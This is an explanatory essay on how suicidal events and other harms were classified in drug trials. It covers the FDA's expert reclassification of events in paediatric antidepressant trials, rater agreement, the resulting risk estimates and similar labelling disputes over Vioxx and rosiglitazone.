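Kelly Posner, who presented the Columbia team's work to the FDA's advisers in September 2004, illustrated the scheme with real cases. In one, a girl set herself on fire, but her siblings put out the flames and she had only minor burns. She said she was angry with her parents for leaving her alone, had acted on impulse and had not meant to kill herself. The company had called this a suicide attempt, and the experts also classified it as one, because the act itself was clinically impressive enough to outweigh her denial.

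Another girl made shallow cuts on her wrist with a craft knife during a period of family tension. She firmly denied any wish to die and said that cutting gave her a release. Here the experts saw no reason in the circumstances to overrule her, so they classified the event as self-injurious behaviour without suicidal intent. A third patient, aged ten, had scratched her left arm with scissors, and the narrative contained almost no other detail. The experts knew she had hurt herself but not why, so they recorded her intent as unknown. The FDA could then count her as possibly but not definitely suicidal.

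Under the same rule, experts can classify the girl in the invented example differently depending on how much the company includes in its narrative. If the narrative mentions only twelve tablets and a quarrel, an expert has little evidence of intent beyond the number of tablets and may well record her intent as unknown. If it also mentions an overdose the previous year, the expert has a second piece of evidence and can call the event a suicide attempt. Her remark that she "just wanted everything to stop" might also persuade an expert that she had at least some wish to die.

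Under the rule, two patients who do exactly the same thing may end up in different categories because of their histories, such as an earlier overdose or a relative's suicide. Clinicians use such histories too, as past attempts make further attempts more likely, though a history is arguably not evidence of what a patient meant this time. Randomisation should keep this part of the rule from favouring the drug or the placebo.

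### Did the raters agree?

All three experts initially agreed on 366 of the 427 events (86%). Two of the three agreed on another 59, and each expert chose a different category for the remaining two. However, percentage agreement can make a classification look more reliable than it is when many of the cases are easy.

Posner and colleagues therefore calculated an intraclass correlation coefficient for each category. For suicide attempts, one can think of each rating as 1 if the expert called the event an attempt and 0 if not. The coefficient is the share of the variation in these ratings that comes from real differences between events:

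intraclass correlation = event variance ÷ (event variance + rater variance + error variance)

Rater variance is high if some experts classify many events as suicide attempts and others classify very few that way. Error variance covers the remaining, less consistent disagreements. With perfect agreement, both are zero and the coefficient is 1. The median coefficient for the seven categories in use was 0.89, so in the middle category about 89% of the variation came from differences between the events and the rest from the raters and error. The coefficient measures agreement between the experts' separate ratings, not the agreement they reached in the conference calls.

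When Posner presented the figures to the advisers in 2004, the median coefficient was 0.86. The coefficient was 0.97 for suicidal ideation, 0.89 for preparatory acts and 0.81 for suicide attempts. Attempts were the hardest of the three to classify, which makes sense because the experts often had to infer intent from very little information.

The FDA also tested whether people who were not suicide specialists could use the scheme. It gave the same training to two paediatricians, a pharmacist and a psychiatrist from its own staff, none of whom had worked on these cases. They rated 64 events, about 15% of the total, and the agency deliberately included a large share of the difficult ones. Three of them rated each event and settled disagreements by discussion, as the experts had. Their final category matched the experts' for 57 of the 64 events, or 89%.

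Some of those matches would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if they assigned events to categories at random, with each using every category as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In the audit, kappa was 0.84. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 30% of the events, and that the two groups achieved 84% of the possible improvement over chance.

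In six of the seven disagreements, the FDA's staff chose the more severe category. Three of these were only about whether an event belonged under "not enough information" or "other", so the audit gives little reason to think the experts were systematically too lenient. Agreement over the whole set would probably have been higher than 89%, because the audit contained so many difficult events.

But the audit tested whether different people would reach the same answers, not whether the answers were right. Solomon Iyasu, who presented it for the FDA, told the advisers that nobody had a gold standard to compare the answers with. Posner had trained both groups in the same rules, so if the rule for inferring intent was wrong, both would have made the same mistake. The auditors also did not check the companies' narratives against the original records. The companies' labels were plainly inconsistent,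 and the results are good evidence that the scheme was consistent.

The agency was satisfied and went on to use C-CASA far more widely. By the time the Institute of Medicine published its workshop summary *CNS Clinical Trials* in 2010, the FDA had applied the categories to narratives from more than 300 trials, which included over 77,000 adults.

### What changed

The 427 events occurred in 377 patients. When Posner and colleagues compared the experts' classifications with the companies', they counted each patient once, using only that patient's most severe event.

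| Patients classified as | Companies | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 78 | 34 |
| Possibly suicidal, including attempts | 114 | 128 |

The companies' 87 suicide attempts in the text search were events, while the 78 here are patients. Posner and colleagues give 114 as the number of both events and patients in the broader group, and they often call the patients "events" or "cases". Some patients had more than one event, so one of these two numbers may be slightly wrong. But their kappas can be reproduced only if the figures in the table are patients out of 377.

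The experts added 26 patients to the companies' 114 and removed 12. Of the 26, half had suicidal thoughts, one had attempted suicide, one had taken preparatory steps, and four had harmed themselves for unknown reasons. For the other seven, there was cause for suspicion but not enough information. Most of these cases were not hidden suicide attempts, but a doctor would want to know about them.

The patient with the preparatory act was an 11-year-old boy who "held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself". The hospital admitted him with worsening depression, and the event's label was "exacerbation of major depressive disorder". Neither the trial doctor nor the company had indicated that he was suicidal. The label contained none of the letter strings in the text search. If the label had been "acute exacerbation", the search would have found "cut" inside "acute", but the company would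 probably have rejected it as a false match. His case came to light only because any hospital admission makes an event serious. If his parents had taken the knife away and kept him at home, the event would probably not have been classified as serious, and even the wider search could have missed it.

The experts removed 12 patients, including the girl who had slapped herself. Nine of the 12 had harmed themselves without suicidal intent, two had other psychiatric events and one had had an accident.

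The experts changed the count of suicide attempts much more. They confirmed 33 of the companies' 78, rejected 45 and added one the companies had missed. Since they removed only 12 patients from the suicidal group, at least 33 of the 45 rejected attempts must have stayed there under another category, such as suicidal ideation or self-harm with unknown intent. In most of the 45 cases, the companies had been right to flag the patient but had too little evidence to call the event an attempt.

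For suicide attempts, kappa between the companies and the experts was only 0.53. They agreed about 331 of the 377 patients, or 88%, which is almost the same percentage as in the FDA's audit. But both sides thought that most of the 377 had not attempted suicide, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance, and correcting for this lowers the figure much more than in the audit. Kappa was higher for broader groups, because the companies were fairly good at recognising that an event might be suicidal but much worse at classifying it. When Posner and colleagues took the patients whom the companies thought possibly suicidal, kappa was 0.69 against the experts' definitely suicidal group and 0.77 against their possibly suicidal group.

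According to the Institute of Medicine, Posner later told the workshop that a third of the companies' classifications had been wrong. The figure appears to come from adding the 26 patients the experts added to the 12 they removed, then dividing by the companies' original 114. That is a fair measure of how much the list changed, but not of how often the companies were wrong, because the 26 were never on the original list. Taking the experts' ratings as correct, the companies wrongly included 12 of their 114 patients (11%) and overlooked 26 of the other 263 (10%). For suicide attempts, a third understates the error, since the experts rejected 58%.

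The misclassification formula helps to explain how so many of the suicide attempts the companies reported could be wrong. Again taking the experts as correct, and assuming that no attempts were outside the 427 events, the companies caught 33 of the 34 patients who had attempted suicide, a sensitivity of 97%. They wrongly labelled 45 of the roughly 4,500 patients who had not, a specificity of 99%. Both figures would look excellent in most medical tests, but suicide attempts were so rare in these trials that a 1% error rate among the other patients produced more false attempts than real ones.

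## Did the reclassification raise or lower the estimated risk, and what could it not correct?

The reclassification hardly changed the overall estimate. With the companies' labels, children and adolescents on antidepressants had suicidal events at 1.86 times the rate of those on placebo. With the experts' labels and one more trial, the ratio was 1.95. The estimates for individual drugs changed much more, some rising and others falling.

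### The estimate from company labels

The first figure comes from the companies' own counts, before the outside experts had classified any events. In *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs* (2004), the FDA epidemiologist Mosholder pooled 22 short trials of nine drugs. Of the 4,250 patients, 74 on a drug and 34 on placebo had an event that the company considered suicide-related. Mosholder read the narratives but did not change the companies' classifications, because he could see which treatment each patient had received.

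He counted events per patient-year, which is one patient treated for a year or six treated for two months. The rates were 0.18 on the drugs and 0.10 on placebo. Because the trials differed a good deal, he compared drug with placebo inside each trial before combining them:

rate ratio = Σ(*a* × *T*₀ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σ(*b* × *T*₁ ÷ *T*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of patients with an event on the drug and on placebo in one trial, *T*₁ and *T*₀ are the patient-years in those two groups, *T* is their sum, and Σ means the sum over all the trials. The resulting ratio was 1.86, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.25 to 2.78.

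Mosholder gave more weight to the 78 patients with serious events, 54 on the drugs and 24 on placebo. Trial sites document serious events more thoroughly, and the category left out most superficial cuts and the girl who had slapped herself. The ratio was almost the same, 1.89 (1.18 to 3.04). In the depression trials, the drugs added about one serious event per 12 patient-years. Over eight weeks of treatment, that would be one extra event for roughly every 77 patients.

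He knew that experts were about to reclassify the events, and predicted that this would change the figures for individual drugs but not the overall finding. He argued that careless labels add noise, which usually makes a difference between groups look smaller. The misclassification formula supports his argument as long as the errors are equally common in both groups. A false alarm this large would require a bias toward recording events on the drugs and missing them on placebo, and he found it hard to think of one.

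### The estimate from reclassified events

Tarek Hammad, a medical reviewer at the FDA, analysed the experts' classifications. For his main outcome, he counted only the patients they had classified as definitely suicidal. His July 2004 draft put the ratio at 1.78, according to the Wall Street Journal report *FDA Revisits Issue Of Antidepressants for Youths* (Mathews, 2004). The final analysis, which he published with two FDA colleagues in 2006, gave 1.95 (1.28 to 2.98).

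The ratio rose between the draft and the final version because Hammad added the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), a publicly funded trial of fluoxetine. TADS had a ratio of 4.62 (1.02 to 20.92) and was the only individual trial to reach statistical significance.

In September 2004 Mosholder showed the FDA's advisers his ratios for serious events next to Hammad's. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) include paroxetine, citalopram, sertraline and fluoxetine.

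| Trials | Company labels | Experts' labels | Experts' labels, with TADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | 2.2 | 2.7 | – |
| Venlafaxine | 1.8 | 5 | – |
| Citalopram | 2.5 | 1.4 | – |
| Sertraline | 2.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Fluoxetine | 0.9 | just under 1 | 1.5 |
| SSRIs in depression | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| All trials | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.95 |

Mosholder's prediction held up well. The intervals around his estimate of 1.86 and Hammad's of 1.95 both correspond to a p-value of about 0.002, so the evidence for an overall risk was about as strong after the reclassification as before it. The estimates for single drugs rest on so few events that one patient can change them. The estimate for sertraline fell from 2.5 to 1.5 because of one additional case on placebo.

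Besides the new labels, the columns differ in which events they include and what they divide by. Mosholder included events up to 30 days after treatment and divided by time on treatment. Hammad stopped after one day and divided by the number of patients. Nobody published a version that changed only the labels.

Later accounts give other figures for the FDA's result. The Institute of Medicine reports an odds ratio of 2.2, while *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020), which defends the FDA's eventual warning, gives 1.71. Odds ratios and risk ratios are nearly equal when events are this rare, so the choice of measure does not explain the difference.

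Even for TADS, the counts of suicidal patients differ. Nine of 109 patients on fluoxetine and two of 112 on placebo would give the FDA's risk ratio of 4.62. Spielmans and colleagues point out that the trial's main safety article reported ten on fluoxetine and three on placebo, while a later article reported 16 and 12. The later article grouped patients by the treatment they had first received, so its 12 placebo cases included nine patients who were taking an antidepressant by the time they became suicidal. These events were counted under placebo because of that grouping, not because a coder had mislabelled them.

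### How more events can give a lower ratio

The Columbia researchers wrote in 2007 that the new estimate for depressed children was lower and more precise than the one based on the companies' labels. They also stressed that the experts had found more suicidal patients than the companies had. Both can be true because the ratio depends on which group the additional events fall in. If 40 patients on a drug and 20 on placebo have an event, in groups of equal size, the ratio is 2.0, with an interval from about 1.2 to 3.4. If a wider search finds ten more patients with events in each group, the ratio drops to 1.7, and the interval narrows to about 1.1 to 2.6 because there are more events.

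Removing false events has the opposite effect. In a European trial of citalopram, the company had listed six patients under suicide attempts only because their preferred term was "suicide attempt", although the descriptions documented no self-injury. Three were on citalopram and three on placebo. Removing them reduced the number of attempts from 16 to 13 among the 121 patients on citalopram and from nine to six among the 112 on placebo, which raised the risk ratio from 1.6 to 2.0.

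But dilution does not explain the overall result of the reclassification, because Hammad's main analysis used only the definitely suicidal patients. The experts had excluded 32 of the companies' 114 patients from that group and added 15 new ones, leaving 97. When Hammad used a much broader group in his July draft, the ratio rose from 1.78 to 2.06. If the doubtful cases had been unrelated to the drugs, the ratio should have fallen.

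The estimate for depression did fall, from 1.9 to 1.4 in the same SSRI trials, before the addition of TADS raised it to 1.7. The claim of greater precision is weaker. Hammad's final interval for these trials ran from 1.02 to 2.68, a ratio of 2.6 between the upper and lower ends. In Mosholder's depression trials, which also included drugs other than SSRIs, that ratio was 2.7 for serious events and 2.3 for all events. Hammad's interval was therefore slightly narrower than Mosholder's for serious events and wider than his for all events.

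The reclassification cut the number of events counted as suicide attempts by more than half, which also lowered the share of patients counted as having attempted suicide. Doctors need the corrected figure when they tell parents how often attempts happen. The correction made little difference to the evidence on whether the drugs raise the risk.

### The dispute over the delay

Mosholder told FDA officials about his findings in December 2003. When the agency convened its advisers on 2 February 2004, its managers did not let him present his conclusion. He did speak that day, but the contents list of the transcript (FDA, 2004) gives his subject as data resources for the study of suicidal events. Mathews reports that the agency showed the advisers the data he had used but withheld his interpretation of them. Officials acknowledged this in April, according to California Healthline's *FDA Analysis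 Supports Mosholder Report on Antidepressants*.

The FDA's reason was that the conclusion was premature and the data ambiguous. His superiors set out the argument after the meeting. In *Office of Drug Safety Cover Memorandum*, Trontell (2004) wrote that trial doctors had probably not asked about, recorded or coded self-harm consistently. She added that the rate of events on placebo varied so much between trials that pooling the trials might be a mistake. She also described how a real bias could arise. Side effects might reveal who was taking the drug, which might affect doctors' or patients' decisions about staying in the trial. If more of the severely ill patients stayed on the drug than on placebo, the drug group would have more suicidal events for that reason alone.

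Trontell shared Mosholder's concern about the drugs and wanted doctors, patients and parents to hear of it. But she objected to his advice that the FDA discourage doctors from prescribing antidepressants to children for unapproved uses, which for depression would have left only fluoxetine. She replied that fluoxetine's ratio of 0.88 had a confidence interval from 0.34 to 2.30, so the data could not rule out that it doubled the risk.

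Leaders of the U.S. House and Senate opened investigations at the end of March into whether managers had suppressed the report. A statement at a House hearing contrasted the internal analysis with the psychiatric establishment's repeated assurances that the drugs were very safe. In December 2003, British regulators had already discouraged the use of several of the drugs for depressed patients under 18.

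The FDA (2003) had already written to doctors in the United States in October 2003 that preliminary data suggested an excess of suicidal events on several of the drugs. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Deliberates Suicidality in Children on Antidepressants* reports that the advisers who met the following February recommended a warning to practitioners without waiting for the experts. In March the agency asked the companies for stronger label warnings about worsening depression and suicidal thinking.

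On 14 September 2004, after seeing the reclassified results, the advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. In October the FDA issued the warning, which described a higher risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. Under the warning, doctors should weigh this risk against the patient's need and watch closely for changes, but they may still prescribe. Critics say that the warning led to fewer prescriptions and more suicides among young people, while Spielmans and colleagues argue that the studies behind this claim are weak and that later data suggest the opposite.

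Waiting was justified for some decisions and not for others. Trontell was right that Mosholder's figures could not show fluoxetine to be safer, since its ratio rose to 1.5 once the TADS trial was included. Mosholder had a better reason to prefer fluoxetine, which did not depend on how events were classified. It was the only one of these drugs that the FDA had approved for depression in children. A general warning needed only the pooled result. The agency could not know in February that this result would hold up after reclassification, and it had cause to check because the list of suicide attempts included a slap. But that was a reason to present Mosholder's conclusion with caveats, so that the advisers could hear both him and Trontell and decide for themselves.

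### What the narratives left out

The experts could correct a label only if the narrative contained enough information, and Mosholder's list of cases shows how little some narratives contained. The entries for two girls on placebo, "self-injurious behavior" and "tried to kill herself with scissors", include no details. A girl on paroxetine said that she had taken 100 tablets, but a urine test did not confirm it. A nine-year-old boy on mirtazapine swallowed four tablets of another drug "on a dare", and the company left him out.

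Details missing from the case records can affect the risk estimate more than wrong labels do. In the European citalopram trial, eight further patients had psychiatric hospital admissions, two on citalopram and six on placebo. Mosholder did not count them because nobody had documented suicidality. If all eight were suicidal, the drug's ratio for serious events would fall from 2.5 to 1.3, and by the formula above the ratio for all trials would fall from 1.89 to 1.58. That is an extreme assumption, but these eight patients alone could have moved the pooled estimate more than the whole reclassification did. The wider search of 2004 covered all serious events, so it should have brought these cases to the experts. They still could not learn why a patient had been admitted if the reason was missing from the company's narrative.

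The companies had also searched their databases in different ways. The maker of citalopram reviewed all adverse events by hand and found six patients whom the electronic search had missed, but it knew which treatment each patient had received when it reviewed the serious events. The maker of fluoxetine conceded that its trials had not systematically collected events after patients finished. The FDA's wider search in 2004 removed some of these differences, but only among recorded events.

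Hammad's one-day limit excluded other patients. Mosholder found a cluster of nine serious events within four days of the end of treatment, five of them in patients who had just stopped paroxetine. The limit is defensible for studying what happens while patients take the drug, but it leaves out much of what may happen when they stop.

Patients who left a trial early could disappear from the data. Hammad told the advisers that he had no information on those who were lost to follow-up. In most trials the excess tended to appear among patients who had dropped out, which suggests that doctors often recorded the event before the patient left. But if a patient left first and took an overdose a week later, the data might not include it.

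The trials also had too few patients to measure the rate of suicide itself. No patient died by suicide in the 407 patient-years on the drugs, but Mosholder calculated that this was compatible with a true rate as high as one suicide in 136 patient-years. Most trials had excluded actively suicidal patients, and those who took part saw a doctor far more often than most teenagers on antidepressants do.

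### Events that nobody asked about

In most of these trials, doctors learned of suicidal events mainly when patients or parents happened to mention them. A patient with side effects sees the doctor more often and so has more chances to mention a suicidal thought, and a patient who feels better may talk about one for the first time. Either could increase the number of reports in the drug group even if no more patients were suicidal. This is called ascertainment bias, and Posner accepts that it may have affected the data. Blinded experts cannot remove it, because the drug group still has the extra reports even when they classify every report correctly.

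Laughren gave the best reply to the ascertainment bias argument at the workshop that the Institute of Medicine summarised. In the FDA's combined trials, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour fell steadily with age, from 2.2 in patients under 18 to 1.55 at ages 18 to 24, about 1 in the late twenties and 0.39 from age 65. Ascertainment bias should have produced an excess at every age, because adults also have side effects and also talk more when they feel better. He added that the excess was larger for suicidal behaviour than for thoughts, and a hospital will usually notice an overdose even if the patient says little.

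Mosholder's counts fit this reply. If talkativeness had caused the excess, the excess should have been largest among minor events, which become known only when someone mentions them. The crude ratio from his totals is 1.9 for serious events and 1.7 for minor ones. This is modest support, because there were only 30 minor events.

However, the FDA found no excess of suicidal thoughts on the depression questionnaires in these trials, which included an item on such thoughts that doctors asked about at set visits. Gibbons and colleagues later used data from such an item in fluoxetine trials to argue that antidepressants do not make young people suicidal. Spielmans and colleagues doubt that the item can detect the problem. In GSK's trials of paroxetine in children and adolescents, 3.4% of patients on the drug had suicide-related events, against 0.9% on placebo, yet the questionnaires showed no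 difference. They also doubt the quality of the interviewing. A study of recordings from two adult trials found that 81% of the interviews had too few follow-up questions.

The GSK comparison is partly circular because it depends on the assumption that the event reports are right when they differ from the questionnaire. Ascertainment bias would produce the same mismatch. But a questionnaire can easily miss an overdose if the patient then leaves the trial without completing another one. Laughren's age pattern is harder to explain by differences in reporting, so a real effect in young people is more likely.

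### Three counts of Study 329

Study 329 offers a check on all this, because three groups of people have counted its suicidal patients.

| Count | Paroxetine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Mosholder, from company labels | 8 | 1 |
| Hammad, from the experts' labels | 4 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 2 |

In Mosholder's count, Study 329 was one of only two trials that showed a significant excess on their own. The reclassification halved the count for paroxetine, and the excess was no longer significant. The rules of Hammad's analysis explain at least some of the fall. One girl was admitted to hospital for severe suicidal thoughts four days after the study, which was outside his time limit. Another girl's event was "mild self mutilation", which the experts may not have considered suicidal. A third took more study tablets than prescribed and later swallowed 20 capsules at once, but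 by then she was in the continuation phase, which the analysis did not cover.

The rise from eight to eleven in the later reanalysis has more to do with judgement, since both counts included the weeks after treatment. Le Noury and colleagues considered patients 039, 089 and 106 open to dispute. Mosholder's list does not include 039 or 089, and if both took paroxetine, they account for two of the three additional patients. Patient 106 is on the list, with a note that she threatened suicide and went into hospital, which makes her hard to leave out.

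None of the three counts is simply wrong. Hammad counted definite suicidality during treatment, and Le Noury and colleagues counted any suicidal or self-injurious behaviour through the end of follow-up. A parent who wants to know what might happen to a child taking or stopping paroxetine would learn more from the second definition.

The choice of counts for Study 329 makes little difference to the estimate for all the drugs together. Mosholder's formula gives 1.86 with eight patients against one. If everything else stays the same, it gives 1.75 with four against one and 1.89 with eleven against two.

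## Where else has a sponsor's label changed the count of a harm?

At least one other antidepressant besides paroxetine had misleading labels in its trial tables. Similar disputes have arisen over how deaths and heart attacks were classified in trials of a painkiller, a diabetes drug and an anti-clotting drug. In the diabetes trial, a second group of doctors classified the events again and the result hardly changed.

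### Suicide attempts under "worsening depression"

Sharma, Guski and colleagues (2016), in *Suicidality and aggression during antidepressant treatment*, compared the labels in companies' tables with fuller descriptions of the same events. They obtained clinical study reports from the European and British regulators for 70 trials of five antidepressants (duloxetine, fluoxetine, paroxetine, sertraline and venlafaxine), with 18,526 patients. The fuller descriptions came from narratives and individual patient listings, which are appendices that list each patient's adverse events.

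Researchers counted 62 suicide attempts during randomised treatment. For 27 of these (44%), the label was "emotional lability" or "worsening depression", although the narrative or listing clearly described an attempt. The same two labels were used for 32 of the 63 episodes of suicidal ideation (51%). One patient on fluoxetine had deliberately overdosed on paracetamol, which can damage the liver, and the table listed only "elevated liver enzymes". Conversely, several episodes of suicidal thoughts appeared in the tables as suicide attempts.

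The companies' coders chose these terms, but their dictionaries limited the choice. Sixteen of the sertraline trials used WHO-ART, which, according to Sharma and colleagues, had no way to code suicidal ideation or akathisia, an extreme restlessness that may make patients suicidal or violent. In three sertraline trials they could see both the doctors' words and the coded terms, and akathisia had been coded as "hyperkinesia".

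None of the eight paroxetine trials reported a case of akathisia. The dictionary is a weaker excuse here, because COSTART, the model for GSK's ADECS dictionary, had a preferred term for akathisia. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the coders used other terms, such as agitation or nervousness. That is likely, but the researchers could not confirm it without the doctors' original words.

Sponsors also label events by when they happened. Sixteen patients died in these trials, and Sharma and colleagues found that the companies had misreported four of the deaths, each time in the drug's favour. A patient on venlafaxine tried to strangle themselves on day 21 of a 56-day treatment and died in hospital five days later. The company called this a post-study death because the patient had stopped treatment after the attempt. A patient on paroxetine died on day 63 of 84 with the drug still in the blood,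 but this death was also labelled post-study because the patient had reportedly taken the last dose three weeks earlier. A patient on placebo died 26 days after the randomised phase had ended, but the company did not call that death post-study. The fourth death, three months after treatment with venlafaxine, was mentioned only in the narratives.

The period in which events are counted can matter more than how they are labelled. Sharma and colleagues used figures published by Pfizer, the maker of sertraline, to recalculate the risk of suicide and attempted suicide for adults on the drug. The risk ratio was 0.52 (0.17 to 1.59) when Pfizer left out the weeks after treatment and 1.47 (0.77 to 2.83) when it included the 30 days after treatment. Neither result is statistically significant, but including those 30 days changed the estimate from a lower risk on sertraline to a higher one.

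A trial of escitalopram in young people had a similar problem, according to Spielmans and colleagues. The published article reported suicidal events in 11 of 155 patients on the drug and nine of 157 on placebo. Two of the nine had already switched from placebo to escitalopram outside the trial. Without those two, the ratio of the rate on escitalopram to the rate on placebo rises from about 1.2 to 1.6.

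How much the labels in the 70 trials affected the comparison between drug and placebo is less clear, because Sharma and colleagues give no odds ratio based on the companies' labels. After correcting the labels, they found an odds ratio for suicidality of 2.39 (1.31 to 4.33) in children and adolescents and 0.81 (0.51 to 1.28) in adults. If the coders used the mild terms equally often for drug and placebo, the original labels would have given much the same ratios, but the tables would have shown only about half of the events.

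Their check also had limits. They had planned to blind the second reader to the treatments, but a pilot showed that the wording of the reports gave the treatments away. The two readers agreed closely (kappa 0.94), but two people who both know the treatment can share a bias. They had no case report forms and had full patient listings for only 32 of the 70 trials. The lead author, Tarang Sharma, said in Scientific American's *The Hidden Harm of Antidepressants* that the regulators could have obtained many of the missing appendices on request but had never asked for them.

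Sharma and colleagues include no reply from the companies. One paroxetine report did explain what "emotional lability" covered. The short trial summaries on the website of Eli Lilly, which makes duloxetine and fluoxetine, mentioned only two of 20 suicide attempts and none of 14 episodes of suicidal ideation. But the summary for the patient with "elevated liver enzymes" correctly described an intentional overdose, which was clearer than the table in the full report.

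### A death of "unknown" cause

One wrong label can matter much more when a trial has only a handful of events, as Merck's ADVANTAGE trial did, than when there are dozens of suicide attempts. ADVANTAGE compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older one, naproxen, for 12 weeks, officially to see which was gentler on the stomach and bowel. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 because of a link to heart attacks and strokes. Four physicians, all of whom had been expert witnesses in cases against Merck (Los Angeles Times, 2008), later argued that ADVANTAGE was a "seeding trial", designed to get doctors used to prescribing the drug.

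California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a senior Merck scientist concluded in 2000 that rofecoxib had probably caused the death of a 73-year-old woman. In emails, a vice president for clinical research repeatedly urged that this opinion be changed "so that we don't raise concerns". Merck then gave the cause of death as "unknown" to the FDA and in the 2003 article on the trial.

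The reason given in the email for the label "unknown" was how others would react to it, not what had happened to the patient. "Unknown" can still be an honest description of a sudden death at 73, and a cautious colleague might well object to a cause that a scientist thinks probable but has not proved.

The article reported five heart attacks on rofecoxib and one on naproxen, with no statistically significant difference. It did not mention the cardiac deaths of the woman and two other participants. To see how much this omission could matter, suppose the groups were equal in size and the drugs equally risky. Each event would then be equally likely to occur in either group.

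| Heart attacks and cardiac deaths | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| With the woman's death | 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| With all three deaths, if all were on rofecoxib | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |

The woman's death alone would not have made the difference significant. All three cases together could have, if the other two patients had also been taking rofecoxib. A result that depends on three labels is fragile whether or not it is significant, and five against one was already a reason for concern regardless of the p-value.

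A lawyer for Merck, Theodore Mayer, replied that the company had disclosed all its trial data to the FDA and that the emails were part of a legitimate scientific debate about the cause of death. Robert Myerburg, a cardiologist who read the emails for the New York Times, thought Merck appeared to be "playing around with this death". Merck's board commissioned a law firm to investigate the company's conduct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, a board member said the firm had found no evidence that senior staff knowingly put people at risk in ways they should not have. A lawyer not involved in the litigation pointed out that companies don't pay their own counsel to be impartial.

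The critics had interests too. After the *BMJ* published *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a lawyer for Merck complained that it was written by people who supported the plaintiffs and had chosen only facts that helped them. He disclosed that Merck was paying him and said he would not claim to be objective either. In a 2006 conference abstract, Egilman, Presler and colleagues went further than the newspapers, using documents from the litigation to allege that Merck had reclassified individual adverse events in ADVANTAGE to make them look less damaging and had changed its procedures during the trial. The abstract contains no examples or counts, so it is weak evidence that the practice extended beyond this death.

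Another dispute concerned deaths in three rofecoxib trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) explain that Merck had followed these patients after they stopped the drug, so an analyst could count deaths both during and after treatment. Their comparison of company documents, data sent to the FDA and published articles suggested that Merck might have misrepresented the drug's risks (Medical Xpress, *Risk of death from rofecoxib in some trials may have been misrepresented*, 2008). Merck's lawyer told reporters that the company had already rebutted these allegations in court (KFF Health News, *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*).

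### Two committees on the same deaths

The RECORD trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) shows what can happen when other doctors classify a whole trial's events, which a few emails cannot show. GSK ran the trial, in which 4,447 patients took either rosiglitazone or an older treatment (metformin or a sulfonylurea). In 2007, a combined analysis of shorter trials had suggested that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks. RECORD found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, though it could not rule out an increase in heart attacks.

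RECORD was an open-label trial, so doctors and patients knew which drugs each patient was taking. GSK, the sponsor, therefore used adjudication, in which a committee decides what each event was using set definitions. Trial doctors reported deaths and hospital admissions, a contractor removed information about the treatment from the files, and two physicians classified each event. GSK did not choose these labels, but the committee could judge only what the trial doctors and the contractor sent it.

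In July 2010, the FDA's advisers questioned the trial's low event rate and whether GSK had found and processed all the events. The FDA restricted the drug that year, according to Duke Health (2013), and made GSK pay for a new review by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic group. Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues describe the review in *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (2013). The group combined an automated search of GSK's database with a manual reading of the case report forms. The search produced 2,911 suspected deaths, heart attacks and strokes. After discarding duplicates and false leads, the group's doctors classified the remaining 2,210 without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

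*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) gives the counts from both reviews, which used the same definitions. Each pair of counts below lists rosiglitazone first. The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, and a ratio above 1 means more events on rosiglitazone.

| Patients with | Original count | Hazard ratio | New count | Hazard ratio |
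|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 154 and 165 | 0.93 | 181 and 188 | 0.95 |
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death | 60 and 71 | 0.84 | 88 and 96 | 0.90 |
| Heart attack | 64 and 56 | 1.14 | 68 and 60 | 1.13 |
| Stroke | 46 and 63 | 0.72 | 50 and 63 | 0.79 |
| Death from any cause | 136 and 157 | 0.86 | 139 and 160 | 0.86 |

The two committees disagreed about the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths that both had classified (21%). The new committee counted 184 cardiovascular or unexplained deaths, 40% more than the original 131. But the main hazard ratio changed only from 0.93 to 0.95, because the additional deaths were split almost evenly, with 28 on rosiglitazone and 25 on the other drugs.

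Most of the extra deaths were added because the Duke doctors treated missing information differently. If a patient with cancer died after a long gap in the records, the original committee usually blamed the cancer. The Duke doctors tended to call the cause unknown, since cancer patients also die of other things, and they reclassified 17 deaths this way. Both analyses counted deaths of unknown cause as cardiovascular, so the label "unknown" increased the cardiovascular count in RECORD, whereas in ADVANTAGE it kept a death out of the cardiac count.

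Counting unexplained deaths as cardiovascular is cautious, but it can dilute a harm, since some of those patients must have died of cancer or other causes. The ratio for cardiovascular death moved closer to 1, from 0.84 to 0.90. Mahaffey and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only events documented well enough for a confident decision. The main hazard ratio was then 1.01 (0.79 to 1.30), so dilution does not seem to have hidden a large effect.

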